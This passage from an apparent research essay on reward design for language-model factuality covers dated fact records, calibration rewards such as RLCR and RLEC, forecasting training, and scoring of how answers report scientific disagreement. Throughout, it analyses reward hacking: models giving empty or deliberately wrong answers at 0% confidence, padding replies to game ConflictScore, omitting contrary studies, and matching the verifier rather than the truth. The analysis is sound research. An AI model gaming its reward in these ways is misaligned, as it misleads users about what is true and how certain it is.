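The first step is to store each answer with the start and end dates of the period in which it is true, its source, and the date somebody last confirmed it.

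The end date is especially important. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) showed this with 50 official recommendations that had later been replaced. The researchers gave models the same old document twice and changed what they said today's date was, first using a date when the recommendation still applied and then a later one. Changing the date alone had little effect on the answers. When the researchers stated the date the recommendation stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the new answer in all 50 cases. Llama-3.1-70B switched in 47 when the end date was in a sentence and in all 50 when it was in a small table.

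Other dates in a record can confuse a model. Oh, Jwa and colleagues (2026), in *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA*, gave models an older and a newer version of the same Wikipedia page, then swapped only the download dates assigned to them. In five open models, accuracy on questions about the later date fell by 38 to 51 percentage points. The effect was small in GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, so a strong model may be safe as a verifier. But ordinary code can compare two dates without error, so a developer has little reason to use a language model for this.

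The second step is to check whether the answer is true at the question's date, $t_q$. This is the date the question names or, if it asks about the present, the date of asking. An answer $a$ earns a reward of 1 if $a = a^*(\phi, t_q)$ and 0 otherwise.

The third step is to schedule rechecks. A record with a blank end date only shows that the answer was still true when somebody last looked. Suppose changes arrive at random, on average once every $T$ years. The chance that a record has expired by $\Delta$ years after its last check is

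$$P(\text{expired}) = 1 - e^{-\Delta/T}$$

To keep this below 5%, the developer must recheck the answer after about $0.05\,T$. An answer that changes every four years on average needs a check about every 75 days. The interval falls to two days if the average is six weeks, and rises to two and a half years if it is fifty years. RecencyQA's classes could supply rough values of $T$, but an error of one class, such as labelling an answer "many years" instead of "a few years", could leave an expired record in use for a long time.

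Many changes are predictable, such as the end of a US presidential term, so the record should also include the date of the next scheduled change. Non-stationary questions need a checking schedule that changes with events. Checking every few years which country was the most populous was enough in 2005, but not in early 2023, when India and China had almost equal populations.

A developer who can't recheck every fact could start with those on which the model is probably out of date. In a simulation by Elbadry and colleagues, checking the 20% of facts that their classifier ranked highest caught 63% of the outdated ones, compared with 49% when the facts were ranked by how changeable they were.

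The last step is to accept "as of" answers. A model without a search tool can't know what happened after its training, but it can state how recent its information is. Let $d$ be the date that the reply gives for its answer, or $t_q$ if it gives none. For questions about the present, the reward becomes

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a = a^*(\phi,d) = a^*(\phi,t_q) \\ \alpha & \text{if } a = a^*(\phi,d) \neq a^*(\phi,t_q) \text{ and } t_q - d \leq w \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

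Here $\alpha$ is the partial credit, between 0 and 1, for an answer that was true on its stated date but has since expired. The window $w$ limits how old that date may be. Without this limit, a model could always earn partial credit by describing the world as it was in 1990. For questions that name a date, $\alpha$ should be 0, because an answer that was true on another date doesn't answer the question.

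### Before and after India overtook China

The population question needs two records. The United Nations estimates that India's population passed China's in April 2023, so China's interval ends then and India's starts then, with no end date. With $\alpha$ at 0.5 and $w$ at five years, replies to "Which country has the most people?" earn the following rewards.

| Reply | Asked in June 2015 | Asked in December 2026 |
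|---|---|---|
| "China" | 1 | 0 |
| "India" | 0 | 1 |
| "China, as of January 2015" | 1 | 0 (too old) |
| "China, as of January 2023" | – | 0.5 |
| "India, as of January 2023" | – | 0 (wrong on its own date) |

In the earlier example of six "India" replies and two "China" replies, an outdated reference answer pushed the model away from "India". With dated records and a question from December 2026, each "India" reply gets an advantage of +0.58 and each "China" reply gets −1.73. If the question asks about 2015, "China" earns the reward, regardless of when the model is trained.

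Suppose a model with old training data gives eight replies in 2026: one "India", two "China, as of January 2023" and five plain "China". Their advantages are +2.12, +0.71 and −0.71, so training favors the current answer most and the dated answer over the undated one. If the "India" reply had been another plain "China", the two dated replies would each have had an advantage of +1.73 for any positive $\alpha$, because normalizing rewards within the group removes their scale. Partial credit can therefore teach a model to date its answers even when none of its replies is current.

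Under this rule, adding a true and recent date never lowers the reward, so the model might start writing "as of 2025, the symbol for gold is Au". A small penalty for dating answers in the "never" class would discourage this. Because the UN's date for the crossover is approximate, a developer could leave out questions dated within a few months of it, or accept either country as correct.

### Where dates are not enough

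Users rarely state a date when they ask about the present. In a live conversation the verifier can use today's date, but training questions often come from old logs. If a user asked "Who is the prime minister?" in 2023 and a developer trains on the question in 2026, the prompt and the verifier need the same date, or the model may lose reward for a correct answer. *Dating the Model* (2026) reports that some providers also add the current date to prompts without telling the developer, and that GPT-5.1's test scores varied with that date.

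Stating the date in a prompt may not be enough to make a model write as if it were that year. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) compared the year models give when asked with the year their grammar implies, such as whether they continue "In 2024 there" with "was" or "will". Prompts successfully changed the stated year in 94.6% of trials but the implied year in only 1.7%. They did not test whether this mismatch affects which facts a model recalls, but their results suggest that a model can report the right year and still write as if it were an earlier one.

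Some questions involve both a stated date and the date of an event. In 2019, the Tokyo Olympics were scheduled for 2020, but they took place in 2021. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* uses this case to show how a model can wrongly use later knowledge to answer a question about 2019. A database that lists only when events happened would lead to the same mistake, so it would also need to store plans.

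Late reports cause a different problem, because TDBench's tables record when a fact was true but not when anybody learned it. Suppose India's new census showed that the crossover happened in late 2022. The reply "China, as of January 2023", which had received 0.5, would have been false on its stated date. A second pair of dates, showing when each record entered the database and when a correction replaced it, would let the developer find the affected rewards and recalculate them. These dates would also show what a well-informed person could have known at the time, which may be a fairer standard for judging the answer.

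During an unfolding event, such as a vote count or a flood, even a recent record may be wrong, because the figures can change every hour and the first reports often conflict. The verifier could accept only answers with a very recent date, or the developer could wait for a final figure. Waiting is somewhat like rewarding a forecast once the outcome is known, which is part of the view that models should state how confident they are.

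Dates are least useful when the uncertainty has nothing to do with time. Ahmed and colleagues' examples include medical advice, such as the routine use of beta-blockers after certain heart attacks, which was standard until later guidance withdrew or narrowed it. The recommendation was in force for a limited period, but the drug's effect on those patients presumably did not change when the guidance did. A database that stored "beta-blockers help these patients" with an end date would record a correction to medical knowledge as a change in the drug's effect.

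Similarly, a verifier can check the dated fact that US dietary guidelines recommended a particular alcohol limit in 2015, but not whether moderate drinking protects the heart. Adding "as of 2026" to an answer about the heart only shows how recent the evidence is. A verifier could still check which studies had appeared by then, but the reward would need another rule for weighing them.

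## Reward confidence that matches the chance of being right

Nobody can yet give a final answer on moderate drinking and the heart, but a model can say how likely a benefit is. On this view, a developer should train the model to attach a probability to each answer, then score the answer and the probability together. The goal is calibration, which means that about 60% of the answers the model gives with 60% confidence are correct.

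### When an answer is worth the risk

The simplest version doesn't ask for a number. The model either answers or abstains, and the penalty for a wrong answer determines how sure it needs to be. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, describe the usual scheme, in which a right answer earns +1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −λ. If the model has a chance $p$ of being right, answering earns on average

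$$p - \lambda(1-p) = (1+\lambda)p - \lambda$$

Abstaining earns 0, so answering pays only if

$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

With no penalty (λ = 0), any chance of being right is worth taking. This is the binary correctness reward, which is why only the lucky guess gained in the earlier example of the minor painter. A penalty of 1 sets the threshold at 50%, and 3 sets it at 75%. When λ is 3, a model that is 60% sure would lose 0.6 on average by answering.

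By the same calculation, the threshold for KnowRL's reward is two thirds. For Binary RAR, it is effectively 100%, because abstaining earns as much as a correct answer.

The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on who is asking. Someone checking a drug dose would want a higher confidence threshold than someone doing a crossword. Abstaining also hides how confident the model is, because a model with a 75% threshold gives the same "I don't know" whether it is 74% or 5% sure.

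### Making honesty pay

A stated probability is more informative, but the average reward has to be highest when the model gives its honest estimate. Suppose a developer penalized the model by the absolute difference between its stated confidence and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A model with a 60% chance of being right would receive an average penalty of 0.48 if it said 60% but only 0.40 if it said 100%, so it would learn to exaggerate its confidence.

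Squaring the gap fixes this. The average loss is then 0.24 for saying 60% and 0.40 for saying 100%, and 60% gives the lowest loss of any answer. The squared gap is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 to judge weather forecasts. It is a proper scoring rule, meaning a formula that gives the best expected score for stating one's true probability. Another proper scoring rule is the log score, which is the logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened.

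If the Brier score is the only reward, a model can get a perfect score by giving a wrong answer and stating 0% confidence. When Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a model on the Brier score alone in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, it began giving empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, and its accuracy fell to zero.

Their own method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), adds credit for correctness:

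$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

Here $c$ is 1 if the verifier judges the answer correct and 0 otherwise, and $q$ is the stated confidence. At 100% confidence, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1. At 0% confidence, both earn 0. For an answer with a chance $p$ of being right, the average reward simplifies to

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The second term is zero when the model states its true chance of being right and reduces the reward otherwise. If $p$ is 0.6, stating 60% earns 0.36 on average, stating 90% earns 0.27 and stating 100% earns 0.20. The first term favors answers that are more likely to be right. When the stated confidence is accurate, an answer that is 60% likely to be right earns 0.36 on average, while one that is 30% likely earns 0.09.

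Damani and colleagues' theorem has two parts. Whatever answer the model gives, it maximizes its expected reward by stating its true chance of being right. Among replies that state this chance honestly, the one with the answer most likely to be right has the highest expected reward. In theory, then, rewarding calibration doesn't reduce accuracy.

The theorem doesn't hold for every proper scoring rule. If the log score replaces the Brier score, a model that gives its best answer and honestly reports 60% confidence gets an average reward of −0.07. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence gets a higher reward, 0. The same is true whenever the model's best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right. A larger bonus for correctness lowers that cutoff but can't remove it, because the log score has no lower bound, and its average penalty exceeds the average bonus when the best answer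 is unlikely enough to be right. The Brier score can't fall below −1, so a bonus of 1 is always enough to prevent this.

Damani and colleagues tested this with a guessing game. The model saw up to five draws from five options with unknown odds and was asked to predict the next draw, but could also give an invalid answer with 0% confidence. When trained with the log score, it learned to give the invalid answer almost every time. With the Brier score, it kept guessing and was right 34.4% of the time. The log score didn't cause this problem on ordinary questions, where it did only slightly worse than the Brier score. The problem may therefore be limited to tasks where the model is usually unsure.

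### What RLCR changed

The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. The researchers removed one or both of the needed paragraphs from two thirds of the 20,000 training questions, so the model would often have good reason to doubt its answer. The model wrote an answer, then an analysis of what might be wrong with that answer, then its confidence.

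They sorted answers into ten groups by stated confidence and measured calibration error as the average gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. An error of 0.37 means an average gap of 37 percentage points. The unfamiliar tasks were six other question sets, including trivia, mathematics and graduate-level science.

| Training | Correct on HotpotQA | Calibration error on HotpotQA | Correct on unfamiliar tasks | Calibration error on unfamiliar tasks |
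|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, plus a second model that estimates confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Ordinary training made the model more accurate on HotpotQA but left its stated confidence at 90 to 100% almost every time. Its calibration error was 0.37, the same as that of a model that is right 63% of the time but always states 100% confidence. On unfamiliar tasks, ordinary training worsened calibration, while RLCR roughly halved the base model's calibration error.

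A model can have a low calibration error even if its confidence is useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. For example, a model that gave 62% confidence for every answer would have almost no calibration error on HotpotQA. A better test is how often a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. The figure was 50% after ordinary training, no better than chance, and 69% after RLCR, so confidence after RLCR was modestly informative.

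Most of the improvement came from the reward itself. When the researchers asked the ordinarily trained model to analyze its uncertainty in the same way, its calibration error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an error of 0.09 even without writing an analysis.

The benefit varied by model. For OLMo-2-7B, calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.38 with ordinary training and 0.09 with RLCR, but for the newer Qwen3-8B it was 0.36 and 0.23. The original model still had a large error of 0.21 on unfamiliar tasks, and sometimes assigned high confidence to several answers that could not all be true.

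### Letting the user set the threshold

Even when a model's confidence is well calibrated, someone has to decide how confident it must be before it answers. In a method from He and colleagues at ByteDance, the user sets this target, $\tau$, in the prompt. If the target is 90%, the model answers only if its estimated chance of being right is at least 90%. The penalty for a wrong answer is $\tau/(1-\tau)$, which is 1 for a target of 50% and 9 for a target of 90%.

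An earlier team had tried this and found that the target didn't change the model's behavior. He and colleagues trace the failure to the usual training formula, which divides by the standard deviation. In a group of six right answers and two wrong ones, as in the Canberra example, the advantages stay at +0.58 and −1.73 whether the penalty is 1 or 9. The target affects the advantages only in groups that contain all three of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and those groups were rare.

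Their method, RLEC, leaves out the division. In the same group, a wrong answer then gets −1.5 when the target is 50% and −7.5 when it is 90%. To stop high targets from dominating training, RLEC multiplies every reward by $(1-\tau)^b$ and gradually raises $b$ from 0 to 1. This doesn't change the threshold, because all the rewards for a question are multiplied by the same positive number. By the end of training, a right answer earns $1-\tau$ and a wrong one loses $\tau$.

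Across eight tests, the resulting Qwen3-4B model abstained on about 19% of questions when the target was 10% and on about 49% when it was 90%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% requested. The shortfall was worst for obscure facts. On SimpleQA Verified, where the model knew fewer than 5% of the answers, its accuracy on attempted questions averaged 38 points below the target, so a user who asked for 90% reliability on little-known facts would be badly misled.

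RLEC and RLCR look different, but the same mathematics underlies both. Suppose a model with confidence $q$ answers whenever the target is below $q$. Adding up its final RLEC rewards over all those targets gives

$$\int_0^q (c-\tau)\,d\tau = cq - \frac{q^2}{2}$$

which is exactly half of RLCR's reward. So scoring a stated probability amounts to testing the model's decision to answer at every possible threshold.

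### From numbers to words

People rarely want a percentage after every sentence, and a hedge such as "probably" reads more naturally. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) train models to choose hedges that match how consistently the models answer. In their method, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, they ask a model the same question ten times and measure how often the other answers agree with a given one. A second model then inserts "likely" into the answer if 60% agree, or "certain" if more than 90% do. Finally, they train the original model to imitate these rewritten answers.

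A score of 1 means the model's hedges match its consistency perfectly, and 0.5 means the two are unrelated. OLMo2 13B's score on PopQA rose from 0.52 to 0.78, while asking the original model to express uncertainty raised it only to 0.58. Accuracy fell slightly, from 23.6% to 21.9%.

This method uses imitation instead of a reward and needs no reference answers, so a one-sided or outdated verifier can't distort the hedges. But a model can give the same wrong answer consistently. A model with old training data might name China as the most populous country ten times out of ten, and the method would teach it to add that this is certain. Eikema and colleagues acknowledge that their models can still be confidently wrong.

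To reward hedges such as "probably" directly, a developer would first have to turn them into numbers. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) built a small program that does this in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* Its estimates were typically within about 7 points of the average human rating on a 100-point scale, and it is fast enough to use during training. The developer could then apply the Brier score to hedges much as they would to stated percentages.

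Readers disagree about what hedges mean. Tao's team collected 50,000 ratings of hedged sentences but kept only 12,762 after excluding those far from the average of their most careful raters. Some of the excluded ratings were careless, but probably not all. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) therefore represents each hedge as a spread of probabilities that different readers might infer. Its system rewrites a finished answer with hedges that fit the model's past accuracy, which improved calibration by up to 58%.

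### Confidence in long answers

A single confidence score can't show which of a biography's thirty claims are solid and which are guessed. In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) attach confidence to separate steps of the model's reasoning, a method they call calibration-aware generation.

To build the training examples, the researchers split each reasoning step into claims, checked the claims with a search engine, and labeled the step reliable or unreliable based on the share of its claims that the search results supported. GPT-5 then revised the final answer, removing or softening anything that rested on unreliable steps. The model learned from these examples to label its own reasoning steps and write answers like the revised ones. Like Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, this method trains the model by imitation, though a developer could use the same labels to compute a reward.

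The scores, out of 100 and averaged over five tests, combine the share of supported claims with their number. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 61.5 to 71.8. Qwen3-8B rose from 65.6 to 69.1, compared with 65.8 for Binary RAR and 30.2 for a method that taught the model to abstain. Abstention did badly because refusing a whole question leaves out the parts of the answer that the model knows.

The labels influenced what the model wrote. When the researchers switched some of them from unreliable to reliable, the answers grew longer, and the opposite change shortened them. But the labels appear only in the reasoning, which a reader may not see. Someone who sees only a short biography can't tell whether the model left out a doubtful marriage date or never considered one.

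### Confidence tracks the verifier

The main objection to rewarding calibration concerns $c$, the judgment of whether an answer is correct. Under RLCR's theorem, the best confidence to state is the chance that $c$ will be 1, and in training the verifier sets $c$. Damani and colleagues' proof works for "an arbitrary binary correctness signal", so it also applies to a verifier that is wrong. The model therefore learns to state the chance that the verifier will accept its answer, which may differ from the chance that the answer is true.

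Suppose the evidence justifies 80% confidence that moderate drinking doesn't protect the heart, and every stored answer to whether it does is "no". A model that answers "no" with 80% confidence earns 0.96, and one that claims 100% earns 1. If the reward depended on the truth, 80% confidence would earn 0.64 on average and 100% would earn 0.60. The one-sided stored answers therefore make the reward favor overconfidence. If they were all "yes", the same training would teach the model to be certain of a benefit.

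A binary correctness reward would also push the model towards "no", but RLCR adds a false confidence figure to the answer. Readers have more reason to believe that figure if they know the developer trained the model for calibration. A calibration test that used the same kind of stored answers wouldn't expose the problem, because the model would output 100% confidence, match the reference every time and get a perfect score.

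Outdated references have the same effect. Recording the date of each reference would prevent that, but it doesn't help with a dispute about evidence. A developer could store "no" as the answer to 80% of the questions about alcohol and "yes" for the rest, and the model would learn to give "no" 80% confidence. But somebody would have to choose that figure before training, so the model would only reproduce their estimate.

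Verifier errors can also make a model too cautious. The HotpotQA experiment required an exact match with the stored text, so a model that knew the answer but expected to word it differently would score best by stating lower confidence. For the mathematics experiments, Damani and colleagues kept only problems with numerical answers, because verifier errors could make training unstable. A similar filter would remove contested claims from the training data.

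### Questions that events settle

Defenders of this approach can reply that events settle some questions. If a model gives 70% odds that a bill will pass by June, the outcome determines the forecast's score, whatever the developer believed beforehand. Training on such questions should teach a model to weigh incomplete and conflicting evidence, which it must also do when assessing contested claims.

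In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events, and on 100,000 more generated by a program. The model was given only headlines from before the date of each prediction, and the reward was the Brier score. On 1,265 later questions, the median of seven forecasts had a calibration error of 0.062. The original model's error was 0.089, OpenAI's o1's was 0.093 and the betting market's was 0.043.

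The standard training formula caused problems here too. With it, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0% or 100%. Without the formula's division by the standard deviation, 7.9% of forecasts fell in those ranges.

Suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening, and half the replies in a group give 90% while the other half give 100%. If the event happens, the replies that give 100% score better by only 0.01. If it doesn't, they score worse by 0.19. The larger loss outweighs the more frequent gain, so the honest answer of 90% scores better on average. But the division turns both differences into advantages of +1 and −1, so claiming 100% gains nine times out of ten and loses the same amount once. Training then favors claiming 100%, even though the Brier score itself is still proper.

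Later projects dropped the division and used other scoring rules. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-32B with the log score on 5,120 questions generated from news articles. The model's calibration error fell from 0.22 to 0.10 on 293 human-written questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The log score is safer here than in RLCR because the event to be predicted is fixed in advance, so the model can't avoid a hard question by giving a deliberately wrong answer.

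In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) compared five proper scoring rules by training GPT-OSS-120B with each on the same 7,076 questions. In theory, all five reward the same honest forecast, but calibration error after training ranged from 0.043 with the log score to 0.095 with a rule that puts most weight on forecasts near 50%. It was 0.057 with the Brier score and 0.110 before training.

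Scoring rules with the same ideal forecast can still penalize errors very differently. If an event happens, a forecast of 1% scores slightly worse than one of 10% under the Brier score (−0.98 against −0.81), but its penalty is twice as large under the log score (−4.6 against −2.3). The main comparison trained only one model per rule, so the smaller differences between rules may be due to chance.

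A model may already have seen the outcomes of past events. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by asking about the next day's events. Each evening, its system gives the model up to 500 questions, and the model searches the web and makes forecasts. The following evening, the system looks up the results, assigns the rewards and updates the model. Three open models became more accurate and better calibrated over successive rounds.

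A single outcome is still a noisy training signal, because when an unlikely event happens, the replies that called it nearly certain earn the highest reward. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* warns that this can encourage reasoning that merely rationalizes the result. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) adds that long training on outcomes can push forecasts towards 0% or 100%, which may mean that the model has stopped searching and reasoning properly.

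The larger problem for the reply is that these projects drop questions that are hard to settle. *Future-as-Label* used a language model to determine what had happened and discarded any case the model could not settle with high confidence. The comparison of scoring rules also left out ambiguous cases. Forecasting therefore removes the reference writer's opinion from the reward, but it also removes most disputes. These projects tested their models on other forecasts, so they don't show whether the skill carries over to contested science.

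A developer could try to turn a contested claim into a forecast, such as whether the next large randomized trial will find fewer heart attacks among moderate drinkers. No one can write the answer in advance. But the trial might take ten years, and it could miss a real effect or find a false one. Next year's turnout will settle a forecast about turnout under a voter ID law, but it won't show how much of any change the law caused.

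Even a well-calibrated confidence score doesn't show why a model is unsure. A model might be 60% sure of a painter's birth year because it learned the date poorly, and 60% sure of a medical claim because two good studies disagree. Damani and colleagues note that their theorem doesn't distinguish between kinds of uncertainty, and RLCR rewards both replies the same way. But a user asking about the birth year needs a reference book, while one asking about the medical claim needs to know what the studies found.

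## Reward accurate reports of disagreement among sources and scientists

When scientists disagree, a model can still accurately report who holds which view, on what grounds, and how strong those grounds are. For example, anyone can check what observational and genetic studies found about moderate drinking and the heart, and whether a large randomized trial has settled the question. On this view, a developer should check whether the model describes the state of the evidence correctly, and reward it when it does.

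### Labels that leave out conflict

Fact-checking models usually sort claims into three groups: the evidence supports the claim, the evidence refutes it, or there is not enough information. He, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Veri-R1*, use reinforcement learning to train a model for this task. The model searches for evidence, picks one of the three labels and lists the evidence it relied on. Its reward is

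$$R = R_{\text{label}} \cdot w + R_{\text{evidence}} + R_{\text{format}}$$

A correct label earns 2 and a wrong one earns 0. For supported and refuted claims, the weight $w$ is 1 if the model cites all the stored evidence, 0.5 if it cites more than half, and 0 otherwise. $R_{\text{evidence}}$ is the number of items on both the model's list and the stored list, divided by the number on either. Following the required format earns 1.

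Suppose the claim is that moderate drinking protects the heart, and the stored label is "refute", with two newer studies as the evidence. A model that answers "refute" and cites those two studies earns 4. If it also cites an older study that found a benefit, $R_{\text{evidence}}$ falls to two thirds and the total to 3.67, so the model scores higher by omitting the older study. Answering "not enough information" would earn at most 2, and would be an odd way to describe a question that has been studied for decades.

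Few such claims are likely to reach the training set anyway. The team kept an example only if GPT-4o, given the evidence, chose exactly the stored label and evidence. This filter removed about 30% of the data, including ambiguous and mislabeled claims that could have disrupted training.

*AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023), an earlier dataset, contains 4,568 claims that 50 fact-checking organizations had investigated. About 6 to 8% of them have the label "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking", which covers both claims on which sources legitimately disagree and claims that are technically true but leave out important context. Using one label for both would be awkward in a reward, because a good answer to a disputed claim describes both sides, while a good answer to a cherry-picked one supplies the missing context.

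Their system applied the label whenever at least one piece of evidence supported a claim and at least one refuted it. Even when people had collected the evidence, only about 10% of the claims it gave this label were labeled correctly. Often, a detail merely added context to a true claim, but the system treated it as a refutation.

Those were small models from 2023, and later systems are more accurate overall. *ClaimCheck* (2025) lists one that gets 75.2% of AVeriTeC's development set right. But a system could score above 90% without ever using the label for conflicting evidence, so overall accuracy is of little use for judging how well systems handle conflict. *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (2026), the report on a fact-checking contest, still describes conflicting evidence as a basic difficulty.

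### How ConflictScore works

*ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) measures how well a reply acknowledges disagreement among the documents it draws on.

1. A language model splits the reply into separate claims.
2. It compares each claim with each document and labels the document as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant. A document that supports only part of a claim counts as supporting it.
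3. A program combines the labels into two measures.

For claim $i$, let $s_i$ be the number of supporting documents and $c_i$ the number of contradicting ones. For a reply with $n$ claims, the measures are

$$\text{CS-C} = \frac{\text{number of claims with } s_i > 0 \text{ and } c_i > 0}{n} \qquad\qquad \text{CS-R} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{c_i}{s_i + c_i}$$

CS-C is the share of claims on which the documents conflict. CS-R also accounts for how lopsided each conflict is. Lower scores are better for both.

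Suppose a model has four documents about infinite scrolling, where a web page keeps loading more content as the reader scrolls down. Its reply makes three claims.

| Claim | Supporting | Contradicting | Conflict? | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite scrolling is good web design | 2 | 2 | Yes | 0.50 |
| It loads new content automatically | 4 | 0 | No | 0 |
| It keeps visitors on the page longer | 3 | 1 | Yes | 0.25 |

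CS-C is 2/3, or 0.67, and CS-R is 0.75/3, or 0.25. Checking only whether any document supported each claim would give this reply a perfect score.

Suppose the model replaces its first claim with "Infinite scrolling suits casual browsing but makes it hard to find an item again." Each document supports at least part of that sentence, so the conflict disappears. CS-C falls to 0.33 and CS-R to 0.08. The rule about partial support allows a qualified claim to score better than an unqualified one.

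A developer could use 1 minus either measure as a reward, but the formulas have loopholes. A claim that every document contradicts doesn't count as a conflict under CS-C, because no document supports it, though its CS-R ratio is 1. Padding a reply with undisputed facts lowers both measures. Seven more such facts about web pages would cut the original reply's CS-C from 0.67 to 0.20, much as irrelevant facts about immigration law raised the reward for the reply about Leon Wildes. The developer would therefore need to combine the measure with checks for truth and relevance.

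### Detecting conflict and acting on it

Liu and colleagues assembled ConflictBench from five existing datasets to test the labeling step. Each of its 2,293 items has a claim and a set of documents, and the task is to decide whether the documents conflict. Some conflicts come from ambiguous questions, and others from contentious questions with real web pages on both sides. In about half of the conflicting items, someone deliberately altered a passage, for example to name Joe Biden as the author of *Dreams from My Father*.

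With Gemini 3.5 Flash as the labeler, the method was right on 93.5% of the items. The researchers examined 50 of its errors and traced 28 to mistakes in the datasets' labels. The method had more trouble recognizing agreement on the contentious questions, which are more relevant to scientific disputes. Gemini wrongly found a conflict in about 16% of the items without one, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 29%, although there were only 79 such items.

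Liu and colleagues then asked three models to write short reports on 100 contentious topics from documents that disagreed. About half of the claims in these reports were conflicted, and telling the models to acknowledge disagreement barely helped. Detailed rules lowered GPT-5.4 Mini's CS-C from 0.513 to 0.502 but raised Qwen3-32B's from 0.539 to 0.558. The measure may be part of the problem. If a balanced passage reports one source's finding and then another's, the first step may split it into one-sided claims and count each as a conflict.

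They also used the score to try to correct answers on a two-choice version of TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions. Each model answered using ten search results, received a list of the conflicts ConflictScore had found, and answered again. Accuracy rose by 1.0 to 4.1 percentage points across four models. A prompt that only told the models to pay attention to the evidence raised it by 0.3 to 1.9 points. On questions where ConflictScore found a conflict, the second attempt corrected 37 to 74% of the wrong answers and changed 2 to 4% of the right answers to wrong ones.

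These gains suggest that the score contains useful information, and the weak effect of instructions is a reason to try training a model on it. But the gains came from feedback at the time of answering, so they don't show what such training would do.

### How scientists grade certainty

Documents that disagree can differ in quality, and scientists have scales for rating the evidence as a whole. Medical reviewers widely use one called GRADE, which rates the certainty of a finding as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomized trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies starts at low. Reviewers then lower the rating for problems such as biased methods, small samples or inconsistent results, and sometimes raise it, for instance when an effect is very large.

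*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) describes two scales from other fields. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' climate science body, bases its confidence on the quality and quantity of evidence and on how far experts agree. The International Agency for Research on Cancer sorts substances into groups such as "carcinogenic", "probably carcinogenic" and "possibly carcinogenic".

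A verifier can check whether a reply's wording fits such a grade. Gumus (2026), in *EvidenceAgentBench*, pairs the GRADE levels with the following language.

| Certainty of the evidence | Suitable wording |
|---|---|
| High | A plain statement, such as "the drug reduces pain" |
| Moderate | "probably" or "likely" |
| Low | "may" or "might" |
| Very low | "very uncertain" |

Hedges that describe the strength of the evidence differ from those that a calibration reward produces, which reflect the model's own chance of being right. A model that has read a review based on moderate-certainty evidence should write "probably" when reporting the finding, even if it is completely sure what the review concluded.

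### How models misstate certainty

Models overstate the certainty of findings more often than they understate it. Lacombe and colleagues hid the confidence labels on 300 IPCC statements and asked models to supply them. Without search, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right 48.7% of the time, compared with 36.2% for educated non-experts and 25% for random guessing. Most models assigned too much confidence, especially to statements that the scientists had given low or medium confidence. With search, Gemini reached 89.3%, but the IPCC prints its labels in public reports, so the model may have found many of them there.

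Models often name the right certainty level but then use wording that doesn't match it. Gumus tested four open models on 65 questions from recent reviews by Cochrane, an organization that gathers and grades medical studies. The models could search for the reviews and usually found them. In 27% of the runs, the answer didn't earn the point for suitable wording, although nearly all of those answers named an acceptable certainty level. For example, an answer might call the evidence low-certainty and then state flatly that a treatment makes little difference. Of the answers with unsuitable wording, 78% were worded too strongly.

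When Gumus hid the Cochrane reviews, the pattern changed. In a sample of 17 failed answers, ten understated the certainty and two overstated it. The understatements probably weren't excessive caution, because the models lacked the combined results on which the reviewers had based their ratings. Language models graded all these answers and no physician has checked the grades yet, so the exact rates may change.

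Models also tend to make claims sound more certain when they rewrite a text. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked five models to paraphrase or simplify scientific findings and sentences from radiology reports. Most of the models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise the certainty as to lower it. Repeated paraphrasing made this worse in the medical texts, where one Claude 4.5 model raised the certainty of 20% of the sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five.

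Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, found a related problem in summaries, where models turned findings about particular patients into general statements or advice. The odds of such a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in experts' summaries of the same articles. Asking the models for accuracy made broad conclusions more likely.

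A factuality reward based on supported claims could easily reinforce these habits. If a review finds that a drug may reduce pain, a lenient verifier will probably accept "the drug reduces pain" because the direction of the effect is right.
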